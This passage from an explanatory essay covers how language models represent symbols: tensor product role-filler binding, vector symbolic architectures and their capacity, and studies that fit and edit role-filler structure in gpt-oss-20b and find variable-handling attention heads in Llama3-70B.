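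Real activations are not white. Meyer and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that a large part of the variance in language models lies along a few directions. A code can therefore use its bits for those directions and ignore the rest. Suppose ten of the 4,096 directions share 90% of the variance equally. One token gives each of them 1.7 bits, enough to explain up to 91% of their variance, or 81% of the total, compared with at most 0.6% for a white vector.

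When there are enough bits to cover every direction, *Information Bottleneck Meets Quantization* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the error per number, here with *R* as the total number of bits for a vector of *n* numbers:

*D* ≈ |Σ|<sup>1/*n*</sup> · 2<sup>−2*R*/*n*</sup>

For uncorrelated numbers, |Σ|<sup>1/*n*</sup> is the geometric mean of their variances. Variances of 100 and 1 have a geometric mean of 10, whereas variances of 50.5 and 50.5 have the same total but a geometric mean of 50.5. With the same number of bits, the uneven pair would have about a fifth of the even pair's error.

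When activations are concentrated, a copy can score high and still lose information. In the invented case, a single token could explain 81% of the variance and leave out everything the other 4,086 directions encode. If the network uses those directions for the details of the text, the copy would lose those details.

A prompt offers another way around the limit. Ten tokens hold only 170 bits, for which the table allows just 5.6%, yet anyone with the model can run the prompt and reproduce the activation exactly. The limit applies to vectors that could lie anywhere, whereas ten-token prompts can produce at most 2<sup>170</sup> of them. Whoever rebuilds the vector also has the model's billions of weights. How much a short description can convey therefore depends heavily on what the decoder already contains, and a good reconstruction doesn't prove that all the information was in the words.

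### What a category label discards

Everyday nouns are short codes too. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models and people lose the same information when they categorize items. They collected 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from classic psychology experiments in which people rated how typical each item was of its category. Identifying one item out of 1,049 takes about 10 bits. If the categories were equal in size, the category label would supply about 5 of those bits. The label "bird" would leave out the information that distinguishes a robin from a penguin.

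The researchers sorted the embeddings of more than 40 models into as many clusters as there were human categories. They then scored how well the clusters matched the categories, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers, so the vectors do contain much of the information in people's categories. The match was weaker within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so the researchers tested whether the vector for "robin" was also closer to the vector for "bird". For most models, the correlation between closeness and typicality was below 0.2. BERT, an older and much smaller model, reached 0.38.

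This suggests that replacing an item's vector with a human label and a typicality rating would lose much of the model's own structure. It's weaker evidence that models lack the human structure, because they may encode typicality in some way other than closeness to the word "bird". Researchers studying the Othello model likewise looked for the wrong concept at first.

Shani and colleagues went on to argue that models compress more aggressively than people do. They scored each way of sorting the items by

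*L* = *I*(*X*; *C*) + *β* × (average squared distance from each item to the centre of its category)

where *I*(*X*; *C*) is the number of bits that the category gives about the item, and *β*, which they set to 1, controls how much the distances count. A lower score means a better balance between a short code and tight categories. The models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories. Shani and colleagues concluded that models favour statistical efficiency, while people keep "inefficient" categories because these help with flexible reasoning.

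This conclusion doesn't follow from the scores. The researchers found the models' clusters with k-means, which tries to minimise the squared distance from each item to the centre of its cluster, the second term of *L*. They also measured the distances for the human categories in the models' embeddings, so they compared a grouping fitted to those embeddings with one that people made for other purposes. The fitted grouping would probably score better even if people and models compressed information in the same way. A fairer test would also score both groupings by how similar people judge the items to be. Shani and colleagues found no correlation between a model's *L* score and its results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so it is unclear what a low score is useful for.

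### Why losslessness and grounding are independent

A code can be lossless without being grounded, as an untrained language model shows. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem applies to the model's random weights, so, rounding aside, its final vector identifies each prompt exactly. But nothing has yet selected its internal states for tracking anything, so on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account those states don't refer. Harnad would agree, because the model has had no contact with the things its prompts mention.

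Recovering a vector exactly doesn't guarantee that the copy refers to the same thing. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, what a vector refers to depends partly on its history, so comparing a vector with its copy can't show that they share a referent. Someone who thinks meaning consists entirely of relations among representations would disagree, because a perfect copy of all the vectors preserves those relations.

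A symbol can also be grounded without being lossless. When a child sees a horse and says "horse", the word refers to horses even though nobody can tell from it what colour the animal was or which way it was facing. The child's detector must keep the features that separate horses from donkeys, or her word would no longer pick out horses. Reference requires only those features, and Harnad's solution depends on discarding the others.

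## Encoding symbol structures in vectors

Converting a network's vectors into symbols usually loses information. Going the other way is easier, because we can choose the vector that represents a symbol structure and prove that every symbol can be recovered from it. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky worked out how to do this in 1990, in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that networks could not explain human thought.

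### The systematicity challenge

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted knowing a language with memorising an enormous phrase book. Someone with a phrase book could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, whereas a native speaker who can say one can also say the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this connection between abilities systematicity, and believed that it held for thought as well as language. They were prepared to bet that it held for animals too, since it would be odd to find a creature that could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle, but could never learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square.

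Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation, that related thoughts share the same parts, presents connectionists with a dilemma. If a network's representations have no parts, nothing explains why the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. If they do have parts, and the network processes them according to their arrangement, then the network is only one way of building a symbol system, much as a chip is one way of running a program. It might interest a neuroscientist, but it would not be a rival theory of the mind.

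Fodor and Pylyshyn also rejected using a separate feature for each combination of item and role, such as *cats-as-subject*, because it leaves the combinations unrelated. To meet their challenge, a network needs a code in which *cats* is recognisably the same item whatever its role.

### Binding fillers to roles

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, described a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In "cats chase dogs", *cats* fills the subject role and *dogs* the object role. Every role and every filler has its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply each number in the filler vector by each number in the role vector, an operation written ⊗ and known as the tensor product. We then add up the bindings:

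structure = filler<sub>1</sub> ⊗ role<sub>1</sub> + filler<sub>2</sub> ⊗ role<sub>2</sub> + …

Leave out the verb for now, and take the same word vectors as before, [1.7, 0.4] for *cats* and [2.0, −0.3] for *dogs*. Let the subject role be [1, 0] and the object role [0.6, 0.8]. Each binding has four numbers, shown here in two rows:

| | cats ⊗ subject | dogs ⊗ object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number of the filler × role | [1.7, 0] | [1.2, 1.6] | [2.9, 1.6] |
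| Second number of the filler × role | [0.4, 0] | [−0.18, −0.24] | [0.22, −0.24] |

If dogs chase cats instead, the rows of the sum are [3.02, 1.36] and [−0.06, 0.32]. The two sentences therefore get different results, whereas simply adding their word vectors gave the same result for both.

To find out who is chasing, we need an unbinding vector that scores 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. The vector [1, −0.75] does this, since 1 × 1 − 0.75 × 0 = 1 and 1 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. Applying it to each row of the sum gives

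2.9 × 1 − 1.6 × 0.75 = 1.7

0.22 × 1 + 0.24 × 0.75 = 0.4

which is exactly the vector for *cats*. The unbinding vector for the object role, [0, 1.25], gives back [2.0, −0.3], or *dogs*.

The method works because unbinding acts on each term of the sum separately. With *f* for fillers, *r* for roles and *u*<sub>1</sub> for the first unbinding vector,

(*f*<sub>1</sub> ⊗ *r*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> ⊗ *r*<sub>2</sub>) · *u*<sub>1</sub> = *f*<sub>1</sub>(*r*<sub>1</sub> · *u*<sub>1</sub>) + *f*<sub>2</sub>(*r*<sub>2</sub> · *u*<sub>1</sub>) = *f*<sub>1</sub> × 1 + *f*<sub>2</sub> × 0 = *f*<sub>1</sub>

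Smolensky proved that every role has an unbinding vector if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The fillers can be any vectors, so we could bind one that is new to the network and recover it exactly, without a list of possible answers.

A shortcut is to unbind with the role vector itself. For the subject, this gives [2.9, 0.22], which is *cats* plus 0.6 times *dogs*. The 0.6 is the cosine similarity of the two roles, so the shortcut is accurate only when the roles are at right angles.

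The proof guarantees that the bindings can be recovered, but this recovers the structure only if the bindings determine it. Describing each letter in a string by its neighbours instead of its position helps in modelling pronunciation, but it gives *aaa* and *aaaa* the same set of bindings (an *a* at the start, an *a* between two others and an *a* at the end), so the two strings have the same representation whatever vectors are chosen.

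### A third role in two dimensions

Adding the verb, with role vector [0, 1] and filler vector [0.5, 1.6] for *chase*, changes the rows of the sum to [2.9, 2.1] and [0.22, 1.36]. The three role vectors can't be linearly independent because each has only two numbers, and the object role is 0.6 times the subject role plus 0.8 times the verb role. An unbinding vector for the subject would need to have a dot product of 0 with both the object and verb roles, and only [0, 0] does.

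If we use the old unbinding vector anyway, we get [1.325, −0.8], which is *cats* minus 0.75 times *chase*. This result is 1.26 from *cats* but only 0.84 from *dogs*, so if we picked the nearest word, we would conclude that the dogs were chasing.

We can still identify the sentence from the sum by trying all 27 ways to fill the three roles with these three words, since each gives a different sum. But we can no longer read off a filler in one step. Role vectors with three numbers would make that possible again, though we would have to store six numbers instead of four.

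With longer vectors, the errors build up more gradually. Smolensky considered role vectors of *N* numbers pointing in random directions, and calculated that the average overlap between two of them is about √(2/(π*N*)). For *N* = 100 this is 0.08, so under the shortcut each other filler is mixed in at about 8% of the strength of the right one. After about 13 bindings, these errors add up to as much as the right filler. Smolensky pointed out that this estimate is pessimistic, because positive and negative errors partly cancel.

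### Sentences inside sentences

Suppose we add the vectors for "cats chase dogs" and "owls fear mice", using the same three roles for both. The sum is the same as for "owls chase dogs" and "cats fear mice", because both pairs of sentences contain the same six bindings. The scheme therefore solves the binding problem for a single sentence, but not for two or more sentences added together with the same roles.

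The solution is to treat each whole sentence as a filler and bind its vector to a role of its own, such as "first" or "second". We can do the same with a sentence inside another one. In "Ann thinks that cats chase dogs", the sentence "cats chase dogs" fills the role of what Ann thinks. We can still recover the fillers exactly if the role vectors at each level are linearly independent.

Every level of nesting multiplies the length of the vector, which makes size a problem. If a word's vector has 2,880 numbers, as in gpt-oss-20b, and a role's has ten, a simple sentence needs 28,800. A sentence inside a sentence needs 288,000, and one more level needs nearly 2.9 million. We also can't add vectors of different lengths, so a network would need a separate group of units for each depth. To represent trees of unlimited depth, Smolensky used vectors of infinite length, which he regarded as a tool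 for analysis and not something to simulate on a computer.

### Keeping the vector the same length

Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, developed in the 1990s, avoid this growth by compressing the tensor product. Their binding operation, circular convolution, groups the products and adds up each group. For vectors *a* and *b* with three numbers each, the bound vector is

[*a*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>3</sub> + *a*<sub>3</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>3</sub>*b*<sub>3</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>3</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub> + *a*<sub>3</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub>]

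The tensor product would keep all nine products separate. Here the result is the same length as *a* or *b*, so it can serve as a filler in a larger structure, which will also be that length.

Plate's scheme is a vector symbolic architecture. Another, hyperdimensional computing, gives each symbol a long random list of +1s and −1s. To store a sequence, it shuffles the stored numbers in a fixed way before adding each new symbol's vector, so the number of times a symbol has been shuffled shows its position. To read a symbol, one undoes that number of shuffles.

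With compression, unbinding returns the filler plus interference from everything else in the sum, known as crosstalk. The vectors are random and long, so any two are nearly at right angles and each contributes only a little crosstalk. The system then compares the noisy result with a list of the vectors for all known symbols and picks the most similar one. This step, often called clean-up memory, removes the noise completely if it picks the right symbol. It can do this only because the list of symbols is fixed. If someone stored a colour halfway between two colours on the list, the clean-up would replace it with one of them.

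### How much fits in one vector

Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, calculated how often the clean-up picks the right symbol. Suppose a vector of *N* numbers, built from +1s and −1s, holds *M* symbols. When we compare it with the right symbol, the *N* matching signs add up to *N*. The crosstalk is a sum of about *NM* terms of random sign, which typically comes to √(*NM*). The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

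*N* / √(*NM*) = √(*N*/*M*)

The other schemes they analysed, including Plate's, have the same ratio when they hold many symbols. Training the symbol vectors instead of choosing them at random did not improve this ratio.

For an alphabet of 27 symbols (the letters and a space), their formula implies that 99% accuracy requires about 23 numbers per symbol, so a vector of 10,000 numbers can hold about 440 symbols. A larger alphabet contains more wrong symbols that the decoder could pick by chance, but the numbers required per symbol grow only with the logarithm of the alphabet's size. An alphabet of 128,000 tokens requires about 55 numbers per token, so a vector of 4,096 numbers can hold about 75 tokens. These limits apply to random codes with a simple decoder. Vectors can hold more with other methods, as Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 792 tokens of random words from a specially chosen vector of 4,096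 numbers.

Measuring capacity in bits per number in the vector allows comparisons between alphabets of different sizes. Plate's earlier analysis implied 0.11 to 0.15 bits per number. Frady and colleagues put the maximum at nearly 0.4 for an alphabet of 27 symbols and over 0.5 for large alphabets, and their simulations agreed with the theory. However, the maximum occurs when the vector is so full that the clean-up makes frequent mistakes. At 99% accuracy, the 440 symbols stored in 10,000 numbers amount to only about 0.2 bits per number.

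A cleverer decoder can get much more out of the same vector. Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations*, compared ten methods on vectors of 500 numbers. One idea is to guess all the symbols, subtract the vectors for every guess but one, and then decode the remaining symbol again with less crosstalk. This works well when most of the guesses are right, but when many are wrong the subtraction adds noise. It is safer to subtract the most confident guess first, then decode the rest again and repeat. The best methods combined this with a search for a small set of symbols that would add up to the whole vector. Their results, in bits per number, beat the previous records for every alphabet:

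| Symbols in the alphabet | Previous record | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 15 | 0.85 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 1.26 |

They also needed several orders of magnitude more computation than the simplest method. As with the 27 sentences, much of the information that a simple decoder missed was still in the vector but was harder to extract.

### Whether the constituents are really there

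Fodor and McLaughlin (1991; first published 1990), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, denied that tensor products met the challenge. They held that a constituent in the classical sense must occur whenever the whole occurs, just as anyone who writes the sentence "cats chase dogs" also writes the word "cats". Tensor products don't meet this condition. In the two-noun example, the network's state is [2.9, 1.6] and [0.22, −0.24], and the vector [1.7, 0.4] for *cats* appears nowhere in it. We can calculate that vector from the state, but Fodor and McLaughlin argued that something that isn't there can't cause anything, so the network's processing couldn't be sensitive to its constituents. According to *Language of Thought* (Aydede, 1997), they thought that a tensor product could at most *represent* a structure without *having* one.

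Processing can, however, depend on the structure without extracting the parts first. Smolensky proved that a single linear operation can remove the first item from a list or take one branch of a tree. A similar operation can swap the subject and object in the two-noun example. For each row [*x*, *y*], it calculates

[0.6*x* + 0.8*y*, 0.8*x* − 0.6*y*]

This turns [2.9, 1.6] into [3.02, 1.36] and [0.22, −0.24] into [−0.06, 0.32], which is the code for dogs chasing cats. It does so without calculating the vector for either noun, and it would work for any other pair.

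Smolensky himself replied to Fodor and McLaughlin that explanation and causation belong to different levels. Roles and fillers describe whole patterns of activity, and they explain why a network that can represent one sentence can represent the other, but the causes are interactions among individual units and connections. He had argued in 1990 that rules for manipulating symbols could only approximate what those units do. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, uses this to answer the other half of the dilemma, arguing that a network merely implements a symbol system only if the symbolic description is a complete and exact account of how the network's state changes. An approximate description doesn't meet that standard. Fodor (1997) rejected Smolensky's solution again in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued): Why Smolensky's Solution Still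 Doesn't Work*.

Another point in the 1990 paper seems more damaging to the causal objection. If we change the role vectors to [1, 0] and [0, 1], the rows of the sum become [1.7, 2.0] and [0.4, −0.3]. The first column is now the vector for *cats* and the second is the vector for *dogs*. Each noun has its own group of units, so Fodor and McLaughlin's condition appears to be satisfied. Yet Smolensky noted that a network whose units only compute weighted sums behaves equivalently with either set of role vectors, so it is hard to see how *cats* could be a cause with one set and not with the other.

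But most useful networks are not linear. Each unit applies a nonlinear function to its own value, so it matters how a code is spread over the units, and the equivalence no longer holds. For these networks, we would have to test whether later processing responds to the fillers, for example by replacing one filler in the sum and checking whether the output changes to match.

Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that a vector can be divided into parts in more than one way, just as 5 can be 2 + 3 or 1 + 4. Guarini replied that the same is true of a sentence, since "Jack loves Jill" could be divided into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A symbol system avoids such divisions because its machinery responds to the spaces, and a tensor product network can likewise have machinery that responds to particular roles.

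Their remaining complaint was that nothing about networks in general guarantees systematicity. One could wire a network so that it could represent *aRb* only if it could also represent *The Last of the Mohicans*. Guarini answers that networks that use tensor products do guarantee it, because they can combine any of their fillers with any of their roles. That is right, but it doesn't explain why a brain or a trained network would use such a code. Some trained networks do seem to use something close to it, though nothing in their design requires this. Symbol systems in general don't guarantee systematicity either, since a programmer could write a grammar in which "John" can only be a subject.

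Aydede thinks both sides were wrong about what their dispute would decide. A language of thought requires representations that combine systematically and processes that are sensitive to how they combine, but the parts don't have to sit side by side, as words do on a page. If tensor product networks meet both requirements, Aydede concludes, they have a language of thought, of a new and possibly exciting kind. On this view, Smolensky's success would support Fodor and Pylyshyn's theory of the mind but refute their claim that such a network would offer nothing new.

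Martin and Doumas (2019), in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems*, later criticised multiplication itself, arguing that a brain that used it to bind parts could not achieve the compositionality of human thought. One reason to worry is that the cosine similarity of two bindings is the similarity of their fillers multiplied by the similarity of their roles. If the subject and object roles are at right angles, *cats* as subject has a similarity of 0 to both *cats* as object and *teapot* as object. This is close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint about separate features. A network that unbinds the noun first will find the same vector for *cats* in either role, but a network that generalises only between similar patterns won't carry over anything it has learned from one role to the other. Overlapping roles reduce the problem (the similarity is 0.6 with those in the worked example),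 but they also make the shortcut for unbinding return *cats* mixed with *dogs*.

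## Symbol structures found in trained networks

Smolensky showed how to design vectors that hold symbol structures, but a language model learns its vectors during training. His 1990 paper raised the possibility that networks might one day learn such codes. McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, have now looked for these codes in small networks and in seven language models.

### Fitting a formula to a network's vectors

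Their method, DISCOVER, tests whether a formula built from roles and fillers can stand in for a network's own vectors. One test case was a small network that reverses lists of up to six letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Its encoder compresses the list into a vector of 64 numbers, and its decoder writes the reversed list from that vector alone. DISCOVER has four steps:

1. Choose the fillers and roles. Here the fillers are letters, and the roles are a guess about how the network marks their positions.
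2. Give each filler and each role a vector, and build a vector for every list from the formula *W*(*f*<sub>1</sub> ⊗ *r*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> ⊗ *r*<sub>2</sub> + …) + *b*. The matrix *W* and the vector *b* stretch, rotate and shift the sum of the bindings. In this case *W* also shrinks it from 400 numbers to 64.
3. Adjust all these vectors and *W* until the formula's results are as close as possible to the encoder's vectors on 50,000 lists.
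4. On 5,000 new lists, give the decoder the formula's vector instead of the encoder's, and count how often it writes the whole output correctly.

The decoder never trains on the formula's vectors, so it can succeed only if they hold the information in the form it already uses.

This could easily fail, because the formula is much more restricted than the network. For example, if the roles are positions counted from the left, changing the first letter from Q to V must add the same vector whatever letters follow. The formula has to represent all of the roughly 321 million possible lists using at most a few hundred pairs of letter and position (or about 19,000 pairs if the roles are neighbouring letters).

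The researchers tried five sets of roles, shown here for the list Q M Z C:

| Roles | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | first | second | third | fourth |
| From the right | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last |
| From both ends | first of four | second of four | third of four | fourth of four |
| Neighbours | start and M | Q and Z | M and C | Z and end |
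| No structure | present | present | present | present |

When positions were counted from both ends, the decoder was right at least 99.98% of the time in each of ten copies of the reversing network. Counting only from the right worked nearly as well, while counting only from the left worked badly, which makes sense for a network that has to write the last letter first.

McCoy and colleagues repeated this with four network designs and three tasks (copying, reversing and interleaving). Positions from both ends gave an average accuracy above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations and 97.3% in the other. Neighbour roles always did worse, although there are 729 of them and only 21 positions from both ends, so the formula's accuracy doesn't come just from having more numbers to adjust. When networks had learned to sort letters alphabetically, a task where the original order doesn't matter, even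 roles with no structure worked reasonably well.

A good fit shows that a set of roles is sufficient, but not that the network uses exactly those roles. For example, roles based on position from both ends would also fit a network that counted only from the left, because the formula can give the same result regardless of distance from the right. DISCOVER also cannot distinguish a full tensor product from Plate's compressed version, because *W* can perform the compression.

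### What a full stop holds

A language model produces a vector for each token at each layer, but no single vector for a whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues chose the vector at the full stop, the first position where the model has the whole sentence available, and trained a separate decoder to write out the sentence from it. They counted a sentence as recovered only if every word was right. The decoder recovered all the simple sentences, such as "The spy helped the poet", for all seven models and every layer they tried. It usually recovered more than 85% of lists of three to five nouns, and more than half of the sentences with more complicated grammar.

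They then gave this decoder vectors from the formula. With the roles subject, verb and object, it again recovered every simple sentence. For the complicated sentences, word positions counted from both ends of the sentence worked much better than grammatical roles, even when the researchers had trained the decoder to produce a grammatical analysis. The full stop therefore seems to store a sentence more as a numbered list of words than as a tree.

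The decoder did better with the formula's vectors than with the real ones, even though it had trained on the real ones. At the middle layer of gpt-oss-20b, it recovered 96% of the complicated sentences from the formula's vectors and 71% from the real ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the real vectors follow the role-filler pattern imperfectly, and that the decoder learns to rely on this pattern and so does better when the formula supplies a clean version of it.

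That is plausible, but the formula also has an unfair advantage because it takes the correct words and positions from the sentence itself. If the language model barely encoded the eighth word of some sentence, the formula would still encode it at full strength. The 96% therefore shows that the decoder reads the idealised code well, and the 71% is the better guide to what it can recover from the real vector. The formula's vector may contain more information about the sentence's wording than the original, and less about everything else.

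### Replacing a language model's view of its input

The full-stop experiment does not show whether the language model itself uses this structure, because the decoder was a separate network. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a larger experiment on gpt-oss-20b, with six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and turning sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question. They replaced the model's vectors for each problem with vectors from the formula, at every token and every layer, and had the model write its answer from those. They kept the model's own vectors for the instructions, because these were the same for every problem.

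The best roles were specific to each task and were based on the assumption that every token's vector also contains all the earlier tokens. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" contains *spy* in a role that combines the position of "spy" (subject noun) with the position of the vector (verb). With these roles, the model's average accuracy stayed close to normal on all six tasks, and the largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Roles that put only the current token into each vector did worse. Roles based only on a token's position from both ends of the sequence did nearly as well as the task-specific roles on the three grammar tasks.

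The researchers assigned the task-specific roles by writing a program for each task that analysed the problem first. In arithmetic, for example, a number's role records which operators have come before it. The formula therefore starts with some of the structure that the model has to compute. The tasks also use fixed kinds of problem and familiar words, and a short conventional program could solve them. In 2020 Soulos and colleagues used a version of DISCOVER that found roles automatically, but only on small networks.

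The formula also describes only how the model stores a problem, not how it solves it. In 7 + −6 * 3, the 3 adds the same vectors whichever number it multiplies. The multiplication presumably happens mostly when the model writes its answer, a step the formula doesn't cover. It doesn't explain how the network computes the stored vectors either. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing the structure of a feather without studying how feathers grow.

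### Changing a spy into an astronaut

Because the formula is a sum, researchers can take out one pair and put in another. Suppose gpt-oss-20b has to put "The spy helped the poet" into the passive, and we want it to behave as if the spy had been an astronaut. The word "spy" leaves traces in the vectors of later tokens, so we have to edit every vector from "spy" onwards, at every layer. Each edit has the form

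new vector = old vector − *W*(*f*<sub>spy</sub> ⊗ *r*) + *W*(*f*<sub>astronaut</sub> ⊗ *r*)

At "helped", *r* is the role for a subject noun in the verb's vector, and at "poet", it is the role for a subject noun in the object noun's vector. The prompt still contains "spy", but if the edit works, the model outputs "The poet was helped by the astronaut."

McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on gpt-oss-20b, with 100 examples of each, and the model gave the intended answer in 90.3% of cases on average. One kind, which worked in 97.8% of cases, changed a number. For example, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 * −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Other edits kept the filler and changed its role. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", such an edit could move "polite" from the tourists to the economists. Moving adjectives this way worked in 98% of cases, compared with 95.8%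 for relative clauses and 89.2% for prepositional phrases.

An edit like this might just move a word from one numbered position to another, without involving grammar. To check, the researchers compared pairs of sentences such as these:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, "popular" is the fifth word, and moving it in front of "librarian" makes it the eighth. But "librarian" is the object of the verb in the first sentence and part of a prepositional phrase in the second. If only numbered positions mattered, the edit for one sentence should work on the other. For this type of pair it almost never did, while the matching edits worked at least 94% of the time. The contrast was weaker for some sentences with relative clauses, where the mismatched edit worked in up to 61% of cases.

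The researchers also tried editing only the vectors at the word itself. This was nearly enough to change a filler, but much less effective for changing a role. The model seems to store a word's identity mainly at that word and to spread information about structure over many tokens.

These edits are stronger evidence than a good fit, because they change one part of a structure and the model's answer changes accordingly. They don't show that the structure is complete, since each edit starts from a vector the model produced and keeps whatever the formula doesn't capture.

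### Pairs missing from the fit

None of this rules out a network having a separate, unrelated vector for each combination, such as *cats-as-subject*. If the filler and role vectors are long enough, the formula can imitate such a network by learning every combination separately. McCoy and colleagues therefore left some combinations out when they fitted the formula. For example, they might leave out every list with C in third place but include lists with C elsewhere and lists with other letters in third place. If the network combines a vector for C with one for third place, the formula should be able to predict the missing pair.

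The results were compared with the best score the decoder could get if it couldn't handle unseen pairs of letters and places. If a list of six letters contains three unseen pairs, the decoder could place the other three letters correctly and then guess the order of the remaining three. There are 3! = 6 possible orders, so it would be right one time in six. With *n* unseen pairs, the baseline is 1/*n*!.

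DISCOVER did clearly better than this on the full stops of all seven models, on all of gpt-oss-20b's six tasks except arithmetic, and on all the letter networks except one Transformer that interleaved letters. As a control, the researchers built an encoder that gave every pair its own random vector. DISCOVER matched that encoder well on pairs it had seen but failed completely on new ones. A good fit on familiar pairs is therefore weak evidence of roles and fillers, while success on new pairs is much stronger evidence.

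For the full stops, success also depended on a penalty that pushes the formula to use fewer dimensions. In preliminary tests on three models, with five unseen pairs, the formula scored 0% without the penalty and 86–90% with it. This difference shows how easily the formula can memorise pairs instead of finding their parts. The result still holds, because no penalty could make the formula predict vectors that had nothing in common. The penalty mattered less for most of gpt-oss-20b's tasks. With two unseen pairs, the formula scored at least 79% without it on every task except arithmetic. Arithmetic reached only 43% even with the penalty, below the 50% expected from guessing.

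This test answers part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's criticism. In most of these networks, an item makes recognisably the same contribution whatever role it fills.

### How much the formula leaves out

The formula can fail to capture the whole vector even when the outputs are correct. Zhang and McCoy fitted the same kind of formula and also measured how much of the variance it explained. For one network that reversed lists, it explained 0.83 of the variance, yet the decoder's output was correct every time. For simple sentences, it explained more than 0.90 of the variance in embeddings from models built to produce sentence embeddings. For the full stops in ordinary language models, they report only that the figure was above 0.60. The unexplained variance could be noise or information that the model needs for some other purpose.

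Zhang and McCoy also used the formula to explain why several other methods work. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that might read the subject of a sentence from a vector. The formula gives such a probe without further training. The probe approximately undoes *W*, unbinds the subject role, and finds the filler most similar to the result. A single fit, with one set of filler vectors for both subjects and objects, produced probes for the subject, verb and object that were about as accurate as trained ones. This is further evidence that the model represents a noun similarly whether it is the subject or the object.

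Undoing *W* should be difficult, since in the list networks it shrinks 4,096 numbers to 256. Zhang and McCoy use an approximate inverse and say they have no principled explanation for why it works so well. In some networks, neither kind of probe could fully read certain positions, though the decoder recovered nearly every list from the formula's vectors. Similarly, in the example with three roles in two dimensions, the sum contained the information, but no single unbinding step could extract it.

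They also reproduced activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one prompt into another to see whether the answer changes. Instead of running the model on both prompts, Zhang and McCoy ran it on one and calculated the other activation by exchanging the subject. The effects of the calculated and real patches correlated above 0.999 in all three language models they tested. However, every sentence had its subject, verb and object in the same places, so this experiment can't separate grammatical roles from word positions.

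### Eliminated, implemented or only approached

McCoy and colleagues use their results to revisit the dispute between connectionists and defenders of symbols. Eliminativists think a good theory of the mind can do without symbols, and that symbols are at best a rough summary of what a network does. Implementationists, such as Fodor and Pylyshyn, think a network can do what a symbol system does only if it implements one. McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism, their name for a position Smolensky put forward in 1988. On this view, networks approach a symbol system as conditions get closer to some ideal, but they never quite become one. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether the relevant condition is more training, larger networks, greater numerical precision or less noise.

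They argue against eliminativism on the grounds that networks with no built-in symbols developed role-filler structure anyway, and that editing this structure changes the networks' answers. An eliminativist could reply that the symbolic description is a rough summary, which should work well on tasks that a short program can solve. But researchers can use this description to change a spy into an astronaut in the model's representation, so it is much more than a convenient summary, at least for those tasks.

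The evidence against the implementationists is weaker. The edits worked only 90.3% of the time, and the decoder did better with the formula's idealised vectors than with the real ones. But an edit can fail because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or fitted the formula imperfectly, even if the network's own code is exact. An implementationist could also reply that the voltages in a chip only approximate zeros and ones, yet the chip still runs its program. Evidence that the deviations from the formula are useful to the network would count against this reply. McCoy and colleagues suggest that they might be, for instance by helping a network combine strict rules with the fuzzier patterns of ordinary language, but they haven't tested this.

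Harnad required a symbol system to have both composite tokens and rules that handle them by their shape. DISCOVER finds something like the composite tokens, but it doesn't look for the rules.

### Attention heads that handle variables

Other research looks for the rules. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studies how Llama3-70B completes patterns. A typical prompt might be "cup leaf cup, tree shoe tree, book rain", to which the answer is "book". This prompt follows the pattern ABA, and others follow ABB. The words are random, so associations between particular words don't help. The model answered correctly 95% of the time.

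Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that seem to do this in stages:

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* at the third word of each example attend to the earlier word that matches it. They pass on mainly where that word was, not what it was. The result is a marker for "A" that is much the same for "cup" and "tree".
2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* at the end of the prompt attend to these markers and predict the next one.
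3. In later layers, *retrieval heads* find the word that plays this part in the unfinished example, which is "book".

The last stage resembles what a computer program does when it looks up the value of a variable.

To test this account, the researchers used pairs of prompts in which the same word plays different parts. In "cup leaf cup" the final "cup" is an A, but in "leaf cup cup" it is a B. When they copied the outputs of particular heads from one prompt into the other, the model's preference shifted towards the answer that the first prompt's pattern required. As the word was the same, the heads must have been carrying information about its part in the pattern. Switching off the heads with the strongest effects quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. The researchers had to switch off almost all of the least relevant heads in the same layers to get the same result.

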